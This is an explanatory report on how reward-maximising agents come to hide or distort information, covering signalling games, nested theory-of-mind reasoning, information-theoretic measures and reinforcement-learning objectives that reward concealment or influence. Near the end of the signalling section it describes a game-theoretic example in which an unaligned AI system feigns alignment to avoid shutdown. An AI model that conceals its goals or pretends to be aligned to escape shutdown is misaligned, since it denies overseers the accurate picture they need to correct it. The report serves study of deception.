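# Can agents that only maximise reward learn to hide information and mislead?

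## What does it mean to hide or distort information without being told to?

A house buyer who badly wants a property may feign disinterest, because a seller who notices enthusiasm will ask for more. Artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions to achieve an objective, can behave the same way towards each other. Sometimes a designer adds a reward for concealment to the objective. In other cases, the objective includes only the agent's gains and losses in the task, and the agent still hides information.

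People commonly hide information without being told to. In a 2026 survey by LendingTree, an American loan marketplace, 22% of recent buyers said they had hidden their excitement about a home because they worried about being recorded, and 22% had avoided discussing their budget or offer. Elite Agent, a property trade publication, reported that among sellers in the survey who kept cameras running, 18% watched to gauge how keen buyers seemed and 35% said the footage affected their pricing. The buyers wanted a good price and had a rough idea of what the seller would do with the information, so they did not need to value secrecy for its own sake. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same example and simulates an artificial buyer that comes to hide its preferences while maximising only its own payoff.

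### What an artificial buyer would need

In a hypothetical example, a buyer views a house and either lingers or leaves early. Half of all buyers are keen and value the house at $520,000, and the rest are lukewarm and value it at $470,000. Keen buyers enjoy looking around, which is worth $5,000 to them, while lukewarm buyers find a long visit a nuisance. The seller watches the visit and then asks either $500,000 or $460,000. An unsold house is worth $440,000 to the seller. The buyer is the sender because its behaviour can reveal how keen it is, and the seller is the receiver because it draws a conclusion from that behaviour.

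The buyer tries to maximise its reward, which for a keen buyer is $520,000 minus the price, plus $5,000 if it lingers. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, for instance "a keen buyer lingers nine times in ten". Policies in this literature are usually a little random. A common choice is the softmax policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the total reward the agent expects from the action and T sets how random the choice is.

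The seller cannot see whether the buyer is keen or lukewarm, so it starts with a belief that gives each possibility a probability of 50%. It revises this belief by Bayesian updating, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the observed action under it, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose keen buyers linger 90% of the time and lukewarm buyers 10%. The seller's belief that the buyer is keen rises to 0.9 after a long visit and falls to 0.1 after a short one. Asking $500,000 gains the seller $60,000 if the buyer is keen and nothing otherwise, while asking $460,000 gains $20,000 for certain. The seller therefore asks the higher price whenever its belief that the buyer is keen is above one third.

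The seller has just done a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's preferences from its actions. The method assumes that agents only do things they find worth the effort or expense. Alon and colleagues give the example of a coworker who walks three blocks to a fancy café when the office has a free coffee machine, and who presumably cares a good deal about coffee. The assumption becomes less reliable when the coworker knows that the café owner is watching and sets prices accordingly.

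An agent plans by comparing what will follow from each action. If a keen buyer considers only the visit itself, it lingers, because lingering is worth $5,000. It then pays $500,000 and ends up $25,000 ahead. If it also simulates the seller's inference, it works out that a short visit will bring the price down to $460,000 and put it $60,000 ahead, so it leaves early. This is opponent-aware planning, which means choosing an action by simulating what the other agent will infer from it and do next. The buyer's reward is the same in both calculations and contains no term for what the seller believes.

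Such calculations use an extension of the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP specifies the possible states of the world, the agent's actions and their effects, what the agent can observe, and its rewards. In the textbook example, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Listening gives −1, and it identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After hearing one growl from the left, the agent is 85% sure the tiger is there, but opening the right-hand door would still lose 6.5 on average, so it does better to listen again. If it hears a second growl from the left, it becomes 97% sure, and opening the right-hand door now has a positive expected reward.

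Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2005, reposted 2011), put a second agent in front of the same doors. The first agent now also hears creaks when the other opens a door, and it needs a belief about the other agent as well as about the tiger. They call this an interactive POMDP, a model of decisions under uncertainty in which the unknowns include the other agent's preferences and beliefs. They assume that no agent can alter another's beliefs directly. An agent can only influence them by doing something the other observes, from which the other then infers what to believe.

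### The ladder of nested models

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to reason about what others believe and want. Agents can do this to different depths, and ToM(k) denotes an agent at level k, which models the other agent as level k−1. Buyer and seller alternate on the rungs:

- The ToM(−1) buyer does not model the seller at all. If keen, it usually lingers.
- The ToM(0) seller assumes a ToM(−1) buyer and applies plain inverse reinforcement learning. It reads a short visit as a sign of a lukewarm buyer and asks $460,000.
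- The ToM(1) buyer plans through that inference and leaves early even when keen.
- The ToM(2) seller expects keen buyers to leave early too. A short visit leaves its belief near 50–50, and it asks $500,000.
- The ToM(3) buyer plans against the ToM(2) seller, and so knows that a short visit no longer earns a discount.

The ToM(2) seller's response is skepticism, the discounting of a signal because the receiver expects the sender to be strategic.

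Each agent in the hierarchy is unable to model the agent one level above it. The ToM(0) seller has no hypothesis in which a keen buyer leaves early on purpose, so it treats every short visit as evidence of a lukewarm buyer and grows more certain with each one. Reasoning at a higher level requires much more computation. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculate that if an agent considers M possible models at every level, solving its problem at level k requires solving on the order of M^k ordinary POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels.

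Papers number these levels differently, and some use the notation DoM(k), for depth of mentalising. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, uses ToM-0 for an agent that acts on its own preferences without considering how an observer will read them, which is equivalent to ToM(−1) above. Deception becomes possible at ToM-1 in that study, and the first agent able to plan a deception in Alon and colleagues' scheme is also at level 1, the ToM(1) buyer.

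### Measuring what an action gives away

Two quantities from information theory put numbers on all this. The starting point for both is entropy, which measures uncertainty:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that an observer loses, on average, by seeing something else. For a hidden preference R and an action A,

I(R; A) = H(A) − H(A | R)

where H(A | R) is the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who already knows the preference. The quantity is symmetric, so it equally gives how much the action tells an observer about the preference. The unit is the bit. Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, explain one bit as the amount learned by ruling out half of the probability.

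Suppose buyers come in ten equally common types, each with its own top price, and each type always behaves in the same way. Then H(A | R) is zero, so the information a visit reveals equals H(A). If nine types linger and one leaves early, the visit reveals 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or about 0.47 bits. If five linger and five leave, it reveals 1 bit. If all ten leave, the seller learns nothing. Randomness in the policy also reduces the information revealed. In the house example, where keen buyers linger 90% of the time and lukewarm buyers 10%, the action has 1 bit of entropy, but 0.47 bits of that is noise, so only 0.53 bits are about the preference.

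Mutual information is an average over all the actions an agent might take. For a single belief change, or for a mistaken model, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which gives the distance of one probability distribution P from another, Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical. Swapping them generally changes the answer, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. In the nine-to-one split, P is the seller's belief after the visit and Q is its belief before. A long visit rules out one type in ten and moves the belief by log₂(10/9), or 0.15 bits. A short visit singles out one type and moves it by log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Weighted by how often each happens, the two average 0.47 bits. This matches the earlier figure because mutual information always equals the average KL divergence between the belief after the observation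 and the belief before it.

Alon and colleagues use the two quantities to make three measurements. The mutual information between preference and action measures how much the buyer's actions reveal about its preference. The KL divergence between the seller's beliefs before and after the visit measures how much weight the seller puts on what it saw, so a skeptical seller scores low. The KL divergence between the buyer's actual policy and the policy the seller assumes measures how wrong the seller's model of the buyer is. If keen buyers always leave early and the seller thinks they do so one time in ten, this divergence is 3.32 bits for keen buyers.

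### A poker face and a bluff

A poker player can hide their hand by keeping the same expression whatever the cards, or bluff by acting as though a bad hand were a good one. In this report's terms, the poker face is information reduction, behaviour that reveals less about a hidden quantity than naive behaviour would, and the bluff is a misleading signal, one that moves the receiver's belief away from the truth. *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a National Academies report on human performance, similarly divides deception into dissimulation, which hides or withholds information, and simulation, which puts out wrong information. *Information-theoretic models of deception* (Kopp, Korb and Mills, 2018) includes a similar pair among its four types of deception. "Degradation" buries a message in noise, while "corruption" replaces it with a false one that resembles it.

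Mutual information detects hiding but can miss distortion. Suppose all keen buyers leave early and all lukewarm buyers linger. The length of a visit then carries a full bit of information about the buyer's interest, the maximum possible. A seller that knows the buyers' actual policy would judge every buyer correctly, but one that still assumes naive buyers gets every one wrong. Whether a signal misleads therefore depends on the receiver's model of the sender as well as on the sender's behaviour. A receiver with a correct model can still be misled in a particular case, but not on average, because mutual information is never negative.

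Hiding and distorting information also occur together. When both kinds of buyer leave early, mutual information drops to zero, so the buyer's type is completely hidden. But the ToM(0) seller does not know that both kinds leave early, and its belief that a keen buyer is keen falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The short visit misleads this seller, although it would simply be uninformative to one who understood the buyers' behaviour. In the example, the difference between being misled and being uninformed is worth $40,000.

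None of this requires the buyer to intend anything. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, likewise defines deception by a signal's effect on the receiver and who benefits, although definitions vary.

### Where an incentive to mislead can enter

An agent may hide or distort information because of its objective. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's framework allows an agent to have preferences about what other agents believe, though they remark that usually only the physical state will matter. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) trains an agent on its reward plus β times the mutual information between its goal and its behaviour. The agent gives up some reward to hide its goal when β is negative, or to reveal it when β is positive. The designer builds this preference into the objective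 by hand, and a buyer with a negative β would hide its enthusiasm even from a friend trying to help.

The incentive can also come from the task's payoffs. In the house example, a keen buyer saves $40,000 if the seller thinks it is lukewarm, and the seller loses the same amount. This is a payoff conflict, meaning that one agent gains when the other acts on less accurate beliefs. If the seller is replaced by a relocation adviser who earns a fee for finding the buyer a house it loves, the conflict disappears, and the same buyer, planning in the same way, has good reason to linger. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) builds a learning method around this idea for games with hidden roles. The agent learns how valuable each state of an observer's belief is for its task reward and steers the belief towards the valuable states. It can therefore obscure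 its role from adversaries and make it easier for allies to infer, without being told which to do.

Whether an agent hides or distorts information also depends on its model of its opponent. The ToM(−1) buyer faces the same $40,000 difference in price as the ToM(1) buyer but lingers anyway, because its calculation does not connect the visit to the price. *Readable Minds* (2026), a study of language models playing poker, separates bluffs that an agent makes regardless of the opponent from bluffs that it makes because its model predicts a fold. Only agents with a memory made the second kind. The model does not have to be right. A buyer that takes a skeptical seller for a naive one will leave early, forgo the $5,000 and get no discount, so in that case the incentive exists only in the buyer's model.

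An agent's payoffs and its model of its opponent are hard to separate in practice. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) write in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* that deception needs both motivation and capacity. They say the motivation comes from what the deceiver gains when the victim acts in certain ways, and the capacity from the deceiver's nested model of the victim. The 2023 buyer and seller paper similarly acknowledges that theory of mind produces deception only when payoffs set the two agents against each other. It is less clear that the capacity has to be an explicit model, since an agent that learns by trial and error might find that short visits tend to go with lower prices.

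From here on, a reward-maximising agent is one whose objective contains only its payoffs in the task, with no term for information, influence or beliefs. If such an agent still hides its preferences or misleads, the incentive must come from the payoffs, its model of the opponent, or a combination of the two. The questions are where the incentive comes from and what a receiver can still safely conclude from such an agent's signals.

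## What do classical signalling games assume, and what do they predict?

A signalling game models a sender that knows something the receiver does not. The receiver acts on what it concludes from the sender's behaviour, and the outcome affects both players' payoffs. Since the late 1960s, philosophers and economists have used such games to explain how words get their meaning, why workers earn diplomas and why buyers and sellers distort the truth. The players care only about their payoffs, so the games show how far payoffs alone can lead a sender to hide or distort what it knows.

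### What the modeller fixes

A classical signalling game has a set of types, which are the possible values of the sender's private information, and a prior probability for each type, which both players know. It also has a set of signals available to the sender, a set of actions available to the receiver, and a payoff for each player that may depend on the type, the signal and the action. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) uses the term narrowly for this set-up and more broadly for any setting in which players can infer hidden information from what others do. In the house viewing example, the types are keen and lukewarm, the signals are a long and a short visit, and the actions are the two asking prices.

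The modeller does not specify how anyone behaves. That follows from a solution concept, usually equilibrium, in which each player does its best given what the other actually does. The sender picks the signal with the highest expected payoff, given the receiver's responses. The receiver picks the action with the highest expected payoff, given its belief about the type. And the belief has to come from the sender's real strategy:

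β(t | s) = μ(s | t) π(t) / Σ μ(s | t′) π(t′)

Here π(t) is the prior probability of type t, μ(s | t) is how often that type sends signal s, and β(t | s) is the receiver's belief, after seeing s, that the sender is type t. This is Bayesian updating. The ToM(0) seller does the same calculation, but it uses a guess about how buyers behave, whereas a seller in equilibrium uses their actual behaviour.

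That makes a large difference to the house example. If keen buyers always linger, they have reason to start leaving early, like the ToM(1) buyer. But if they all leave early, the seller asks $500,000 anyway, like the ToM(2) seller, and they might as well stay and enjoy the tour. In the only equilibrium, half of the keen buyers linger, and the other half leave early along with all the lukewarm ones. After a short visit the seller correctly believes that the buyer is keen with probability one third. At that belief both prices are worth the same to the seller, and it asks the lower one an eighth of the time. A keen buyer then ends up $25,000 ahead on average whether it lingers or leaves, the same as a buyer who never thought about the seller, so hiding earns it nothing. The visit reveals 0.31 bits, compared with 1 bit if all keen buyers lingered.

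Sobel calls an equilibrium separating if each type of sender sends a different signal, so the receiver can tell which type it faces. If all types send the same signal, the equilibrium is pooling and the receiver learns nothing from it. The equilibrium in the house example is partially revealing, which falls between the two.

### Shared interests, costly signals and free talk

The philosopher David Lewis analysed signalling games in which the sender and receiver share the same interests. As the essay *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* describes it, the sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, the receiver acts, and both receive payoffs that depend on the state and the action. Suppose the weather is wet or dry, the receiver can pack an umbrella or sunglasses, and both players earn 1 if the choice suits the weather. A red flag has no built-in meaning, but it comes to mean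 rain once the sender raises red in the wet and blue in the dry, and the receiver packs accordingly. Neither player can then gain by changing alone. The opposite code would work equally well. The essay *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* uses these games to model how a child learns to associate the sound "dog" with a dog.

A sender with the same interests as the receiver has no reason to mislead it, but Sobel points out that communication can still fail. If the sender picks flags without looking at the weather, the receiver does best to ignore them, and then the sender has no reason to start looking. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium.

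The economist Michael Spence introduced a conflict of interest. Workers know how productive they are, employers do not, and every worker wants a high wage. Workers cannot demonstrate their ability directly, but they can get an education, which takes less effort for high-ability workers. In the version taught by MIT OpenCourseWare, an amount s of education takes a worker of productivity θ effort worth s/θ in wages. Employers pay what they expect the worker to produce. Suppose productivity is either 1 or 2. A low-ability worker who passed for a high-ability one would earn 1 more, but an education of s = 1 would take effort worth 1, leaving no net gain. The same education takes a high-ability worker effort worth only 0.5, leaving a net 1.5, so employers can correctly infer ability from education.

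The diploma is informative because it costs low-ability workers more, but the expense of getting it is pure waste in this model. High-ability workers would have kept the full 2 if employers could see their ability. Sobel also notes that, oddly, the amount of education depends on which types exist and not on how common they are. If nine workers in ten had high ability and nobody studied, everyone could earn 1.9. That outcome is also an equilibrium, as are many others, so the theory needs extra assumptions to predict just one.

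Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff. Spence's workers could convey nothing through cheap talk, because they all prefer the higher wage and would all say whatever brings it. A house buyer who simply announces a lack of interest has the same problem. Cheap talk can inform only if different types of sender want different things from the receiver.

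### How much a biased adviser can convey

Crawford and Sobel's standard example has a sender and receiver who mostly agree. The hidden quantity m is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver chooses a number y, and the payoffs are

receiver: −(y − m)²  sender: −(y − m − b)²

The receiver wants y to equal m, and the sender wants it to equal m + b, where b is the sender's bias. For example, suppose m is the right budget for a public project, in millions of dollars. An official (the sender) knows m, and a minister (the receiver) sets the budget, y. If b = 1/20, the official always wants $50,000 more than the right amount.

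Complete honesty is not an equilibrium here, as Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji (1992) check directly. If the minister believed every figure, the official could add $50,000 and get exactly the budget it wanted. A minister who knew this would stop believing the figures. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium the sender instead divides the range of possible values of m into intervals and in effect reports only which interval m lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

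The cutoffs between intervals, a₁, a₂ and so on, follow from two facts. The receiver's best reply to an interval is its midpoint, because all values inside are equally likely. And a sender whose m sits exactly on a cutoff must be indifferent between the messages on either side. If it preferred the upper one, so would senders just below it, and the cutoff would have to move. This boundary sender's ideal is aᵢ + b, so the two midpoints must be equally far from that point:

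(aᵢ + b) − (aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 = (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2 − (aᵢ + b)

Rearranging gives

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. The sender always has an incentive to exaggerate slightly, so a high claim must be vague enough that a sender who observed a lower value does not want to make it.

Starting from a₀ = 0 and adding up the intervals, Utgoff (2005), in *Credible Signaling in the “Letter of Recommendation” Game*, obtains

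aᵢ = i·a₁ + 2i(i − 1)b

The last of N intervals must end at 1, and a₁ must be positive, so an equilibrium with N messages requires 2N(N − 1)b < 1. With b = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. For three messages, 3a₁ + 0.6 = 1, which gives a₁ = 2/15 and a₂ = 7/15.

In the budget example, the official can say "small" for anything below about $133,000, "medium" up to $467,000, and "large" above that. The minister responds with $67,000, $300,000 or $733,000. An official whose project needs $133,000 would like $183,000, which is about $117,000 from both $67,000 and $300,000.

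The value of m fully determines the message, so the information conveyed is the entropy of the message:

(2/15) log₂(15/2) + (5/15) log₂(15/5) + (8/15) log₂(15/8) ≈ 1.40 bits

The same calculation for other biases gives the following.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Cutoffs | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7 | six, from 0.02 to 0.74 | 2.55 bits |
| 1/20 | 3 | 2/15 and 7/15 | 1.40 bits |
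| 1/10 | 2 | 3/10 | 0.88 bits |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | none | 0 bits |

Two messages are possible only if 4b < 1, and the lower interval shrinks to nothing as b approaches 1/4. Once b reaches 1/4, no message can convey any information, even though the official's and the minister's interests are far from completely opposed and both still agree that bigger needs call for bigger budgets.

These figures are maximums. At b = 1/20 there is also a two-message equilibrium, split at 0.4, and a babbling equilibrium. Before the sender learns m, both players prefer the equilibrium with the most messages, but the equilibrium conditions do not guarantee that they will reach it.

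### Vague messages and correct beliefs

A minister who hears "medium" correctly concludes that the project needs between $133,000 and $467,000. The minister grants $300,000, which is too much for some of these projects and too little for others. These errors cancel out, so on average the official gets no more money than by telling the truth.

The official's bias hurts the official too. The minister's expected squared error is 0.0159, and the official's expected loss is this plus b² (0.0025), or 0.0184. If the official could commit to reporting m exactly, the minister would make no errors and the official would lose only b². The official would gladly make that promise before learning m, but the minister knows it would want to break it afterwards.

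An individual message can still move the receiver's guess further from the truth. With no message, the minister's best guess is $500,000. If the right budget is $450,000, hearing "medium" moves that guess to $300,000, even though nobody has said anything false. The minister is still better off listening on average.

Whether such cases count as deception depends on the definition. *AI Deception* defines deception by its effect and benefit. Definitions of this kind include what *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, by Fallis and Lewis, calls "functional deception", such as the tricks of fireflies and butterflies. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez objects that these definitions are too broad. He models the sender and receiver as jointly managing a communication channel, each with its own measure of error, and finds perfectly cooperative arrangements that would be deceptive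 under these definitions. The objection seems right for coarse messages, because a receiver that knows how coarse they are is missing information but does not have a wrong model of the sender.

### Why a complete opponent says nothing useful

When one player's gain is always the other's loss, the sender's message carries no information in equilibrium. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) gives the argument. If the message were informative, the receiver would use it to raise its own payoff, which would lower the sender's, so the sender would do better to make the message uninformative. The receiver then ignores it. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) reports the same result for games in which a deceiver can distort a signal to a fully opposed target. The best distortion leaves the target with no information. Consistent lies would still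 convey information, because a target that knows the deceiver's policy can reverse them.

Before D-Day in 1944, the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest a landing at Calais. The Germans overdefended Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Yet in equilibrium the Germans should have ignored the message, because it came from an enemy and was easy to fake. Crawford asks why anyone would be fooled by such a message, though he admits that the real events were more complicated.

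### Exploiting a signal that others trust

Fireflies show how a deceptive signal can work for a while. *Photinus* males fly towards the flashes of females of their own species, and both sexes gain when they meet. Predatory females of the genus *Photuris* copy these flashes and eat the males that come. The imitation works because the males evolved to respond to honest signals.

Suppose a male firefly gains 1 from reaching a mate and loses 5 from meeting a predator. Approaching flashes benefits him on average only if more than five in six come from real mates. If the share falls to half, a male that still approaches every flash loses 2 on average. More cautious males then leave more offspring, and the predators' imitation becomes less effective. El-Hani, Queiroz and Stjernfelt describe a system of deceptive and counterdeceptive signalling in their study of fireflies. If the males' caution catches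 up with the true share of predators, some males may still be killed, but males as a group no longer overestimate how likely a flash is to come from a mate. The flash remains useful to them as long as enough real mates keep using it.

People can also be slow to adjust. Crawford reports an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a number to a receiver, who then chose a number. The receiver wanted to match the true number, and the sender wanted the receiver's choice to be b higher than the true number. With b = 0, senders told the truth and receivers believed them. With b = 2, the only equilibrium is babbling, yet the messages rose with the true number. Senders exaggerated, but less than they could have, and receivers believed them more than they should have. Messages conveyed less information as b rose, as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts.

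Crawford explains the pattern with level-k reasoning, which resembles the levels of ToM. Level-0 senders tell the truth, and level-0 receivers believe them. A level-1 sender adds b to the true number, and a level-1 receiver subtracts b from the message. A level-2 sender expects that subtraction and adds 2b, and so on. A receiver one level behind the sender makes the choice the sender wants. In *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003), Crawford mixes such players with fully rational ones. In some of the main cases, the rational players exploit the others without being fooled. So a sender can profit from a costless lie if some receivers have the wrong model of that sender.

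### What is built in and what is derived

The modeller of a signalling game chooses the payoffs, which determine how far the sender's and receiver's interests conflict. In the budget example, the number b sets the size of that conflict. The modeller also chooses the channel, meaning what the sender can do, what the receiver sees and how much each signal reduces the sender's payoff. But the modeller doesn't tell the official to be vague. The official is a reward-maximising agent, because the three messages, their cutoffs and the minister's replies all follow from the payoffs and the equilibrium conditions.

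What the receiver learns depends as much on how senders can communicate as on their conflict of interest. Sobel compares three versions of a game in which all senders want the receiver to think highly of them. When senders can freely claim anything, the receiver learns nothing. When they can send costly signals such as education, the receiver can learn every sender's type, but the senders waste effort. When they can prove their type and cannot lie, the receiver learns every type without that waste. The best type proves itself, the next best does the same to avoid being grouped with lower types, and so on. A designer could therefore change how much agents hide by changing how they can communicate, without changing their objectives.

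In an example from Ward and colleagues, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with a human's preferences, and it knows which. It earns 1 for acting in line with its type and loses 1 otherwise. It also earns 10 if the human leaves it running and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. The human wants to shut down only unaligned systems. If both types acted in line with their type, the human would shut down every unhelpful system. An unaligned system therefore does better to help, scoring 9 instead of −9, and in the resulting equilibrium both types help. The unaligned system pretends to be aligned because the modeller gave it a strong preference for staying on. The equilibrium is also fragile, because the human is exactly indifferent about shutting down a helpful system. If slightly more than half of the systems were unaligned, the human would shut them all down.

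Classical signalling games also assume equilibrium, which is a strong assumption because it gives the receiver a correct model of the sender from the start. Crawford remarks that with enough repetition in a stable setting "even amoebas can learn to play an equilibrium", but players in a new situation have to work out what the other will do. People tend to stop after a few steps of this reasoning, as do the agents on the ToM ladder.

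## How do designers reward agents directly for hiding information?

In Crawford and Sobel's game, the official is vague because of the payoffs, but designers who want an agent to keep a secret often reward it directly for secrecy. They hand-craft an objective that adds a term for hiding, revealing, influencing or deceiving to the task's rewards. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, collects rewards and shifts its policy towards the actions that earned more. The survey *AI Deception* uses "deceptive reinforcement learning" to mean training that explicitly includes a deceptive objective.

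### A price on each bit

Strouse and colleagues use one of the simplest objectives of this kind. Their sender knows which of several goals will earn a reward in the current episode, meaning one run of the task. The receiver has to infer the goal by watching the sender. The sender maximises

J = E[r] + β I(A; G | S)

where E[r] is the expected reward and I(A; G | S) is how much the sender's action A reveals about the goal G to a receiver that can already see the sender's state S, such as its position on a map. The coefficient β, which is negative for hiding and positive for revealing, acts as a price per bit. At β = 0 the sender is an ordinary reward-maximising agent.

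To calculate the information term, Strouse and colleagues first average the sender's policies over all goals, weighted by how common each goal is:

π₀(a | s) = Σ ρ(g) π_g(a | s)

Here π_g is the policy for goal g and ρ(g) is how often that goal comes up. The average π₀ is the "base policy", the sender's habit as it looks to someone who does not know the goal. The information term is then the average KL divergence of the actual policy from this habit:

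I(A; G | S) = E[ D(π_g(a | s) ‖ π₀(a | s)) ]

Suppose the sender stands at a junction, and its goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If it turns towards the goal straight away, its policy is "always left" or "always right", while the base policy is half and half. The divergence is 1 bit. If it walks straight on whatever the goal, the two policies match and the divergence is zero. The sender therefore trains on a modified reward:

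r̃ = r + β D(π_g(a | s) ‖ π₀(a | s))

With β = −0.025, turning at the junction loses the sender 0.025, and walking on loses it nothing.

Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a goal at random and let the sender play an episode with its current policy for that goal.
2. At every step, calculate the divergence and add β times that amount to the reward.
3. Add up the modified rewards from that step onwards, and compare the total with the sender's estimate of what it would collect from there.
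4. Make the chosen action more likely if the total beat the estimate, and less likely if it fell short. Also shift the policy directly towards more divergence in the current state if β is positive, or less if it is negative.
5. Move the estimate closer to the total.

In symbols, the change to the policy in step 4 follows

A(t) ∇log π_g(a_t | s_t) + β ∇D(π_g(a | s_t) ‖ π₀(a | s_t))

where A(t) is the difference between the total and the estimate. The second part changes what the sender gives away now. The first part steers it towards later states where it can collect rewards and also reveal more, or less, as the designer wishes.

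The sender trains alone, with no model of the receiver and no contact with it. Designers only need to know whether the receiver will be a friend or a foe, because that determines the sign of β.

A second version of the objective uses I(S; G), the information the sender's states give about its goal. It suits a receiver that can see where a robot is but not its actions, such as the torques at its joints. The method has to count how often the sender visits each state under each goal. It then gives a bonus or penalty that depends on log(p(s | g)/p(s)), which is high when a state is much more common under the current goal than in general.

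### Testing the sender against a receiver

Strouse and colleagues first tried the method on a 5 × 5 grid with possible goals in the top left and top right corners. Reaching the correct goal earned a reward of 1, and reaching the wrong one earned −1. With β = 0.025, the sender moved sideways towards the correct corner from its first step. With β = −0.025, it went up as far as it could and turned only when it had to. Both routes are equally short, so the sender lost no reward by hiding the goal.

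They then froze the sender's policy and trained a receiver to reach the same goal by watching it. Receivers took about 30% longer when the sender hid the goal than when it shared it, and the sender won the race more often by a similar margin. When β was zero, the results fell in between, closer to those for sharing. The tests used five senders of each kind, each facing the best of ten receivers, so the results do not depend on a weak opponent. Because the receivers had trained on the sender's actual behaviour, the sender could withhold information from them but could not count on them to keep misreading it.

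In the second game, each agent had to pick up a key before it could open the correct one of two doors. The sender could take a key that opened only one door, or hide its goal by taking a longer route to a master key that opened both. The receiver started closer to the doors and could win if it learned the goal early. With β = 0 or 0.25, the sender took the short route, and the receiver beat or tied it in nearly every episode. With β = −0.25, from about half of its starting positions, the sender learned to fetch the master key, and the receiver beat or tied it much less than half the time. The sender learned to give up reward for secrecy while training alone, before it had a competitor that made secrecy useful.

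Designers can also add a similar penalty for unrelated reasons. Strouse and colleagues note that Teh and colleagues (2017) kept an agent's policies for different goals close to a shared default policy so that skills would transfer between tasks. This corresponds to a negative β. The agent's goal could therefore become harder to infer from its actions, even if its designer only wanted skills to transfer.

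### When fewer bits mean less reward for the receiver

Strouse and colleagues describe a simple case in which optimising information and optimising reward coincide. There are two possible goals, and the receiver earns r for naming the correct one and nothing otherwise. It names the goal it thinks more likely. If it gives that goal probability p, its chance of error is 1 − p and its expected reward is p × r. With two goals, entropy rises whenever the chance of error rises, so a sender that makes the receiver more uncertain also lowers the receiver's expected reward. The sender cannot change how uncertain the receiver is before it sees anything, so maximising the uncertainty that remains is the same as minimising the information revealed.

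This holds for any single belief, but it can fail on average. Suppose the two goals are equally common. A sender that fully reveals its goal in 40% of episodes and reveals nothing in the rest conveys 0.4 bits on average, and the receiver names the right goal 70% of the time. In every episode, a second sender gives a hint that is right 75% of the time. This conveys only 0.19 bits, but the receiver now names the right goal 75% of the time. The rankings by information and by reward agree when the sender reveals everything or nothing. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship becomes more complicated with more goals, longer episodes or other rewards, and they treat information as a general-purpose substitute for the reward a sender will face later.

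### Bonuses for influence and for reading minds

A designer can also reward an agent for its effect on others. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give agent k a reward of αe + βc, where e is the reward from the task and c is its causal influence:

c = Σ D( p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) )

The sum is over the other agents j. For each j, agent k compares how j is likely to act after k's actual move with how j would act on average across the moves k might have made instead. On average, c equals the mutual information between the agents' actions.

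The main tests were two games for five agents who earn 1 for each apple they collect. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and in *Harvest*, they stop growing back if the agents pick them too fast. The group's total reward rose with the bonus, although the usual worry is that agents will neglect the task for an added term. In *Cleanup*, the total was 89 without the bonus and 166 to 392 for three versions with it. In *Harvest*, it was 485 without the bonus and 588 to 1,073 with it. These totals do not show whether an influencer gave up any of its own reward. Jaques and colleagues also excluded *Harvest* runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because its failure raised the total for everyone else. One influencer in *Cleanup* learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so others could tell from its movements that there were apples they could not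 see.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the bonus does not depend on who benefits, and the house example illustrates this. Against the naive seller, a keen buyer that lingers half the time earns 1 bit of influence on every visit, whether it has just pushed the price up or down. A buyer that always leaves early gets the low price every time but earns no influence bonus, because its policy includes no other kind of visit to compare with.

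Jaques and colleagues accept that influence may be uncooperative, but they argue that messages are safer because the listener maximises its own task reward and can ignore messages that do not help. In their experiments, agents that were more influenced by messages tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. However, the agents met repeatedly, so a liar would have lost its influence. Jaques and colleagues say the result may not hold for a single encounter.

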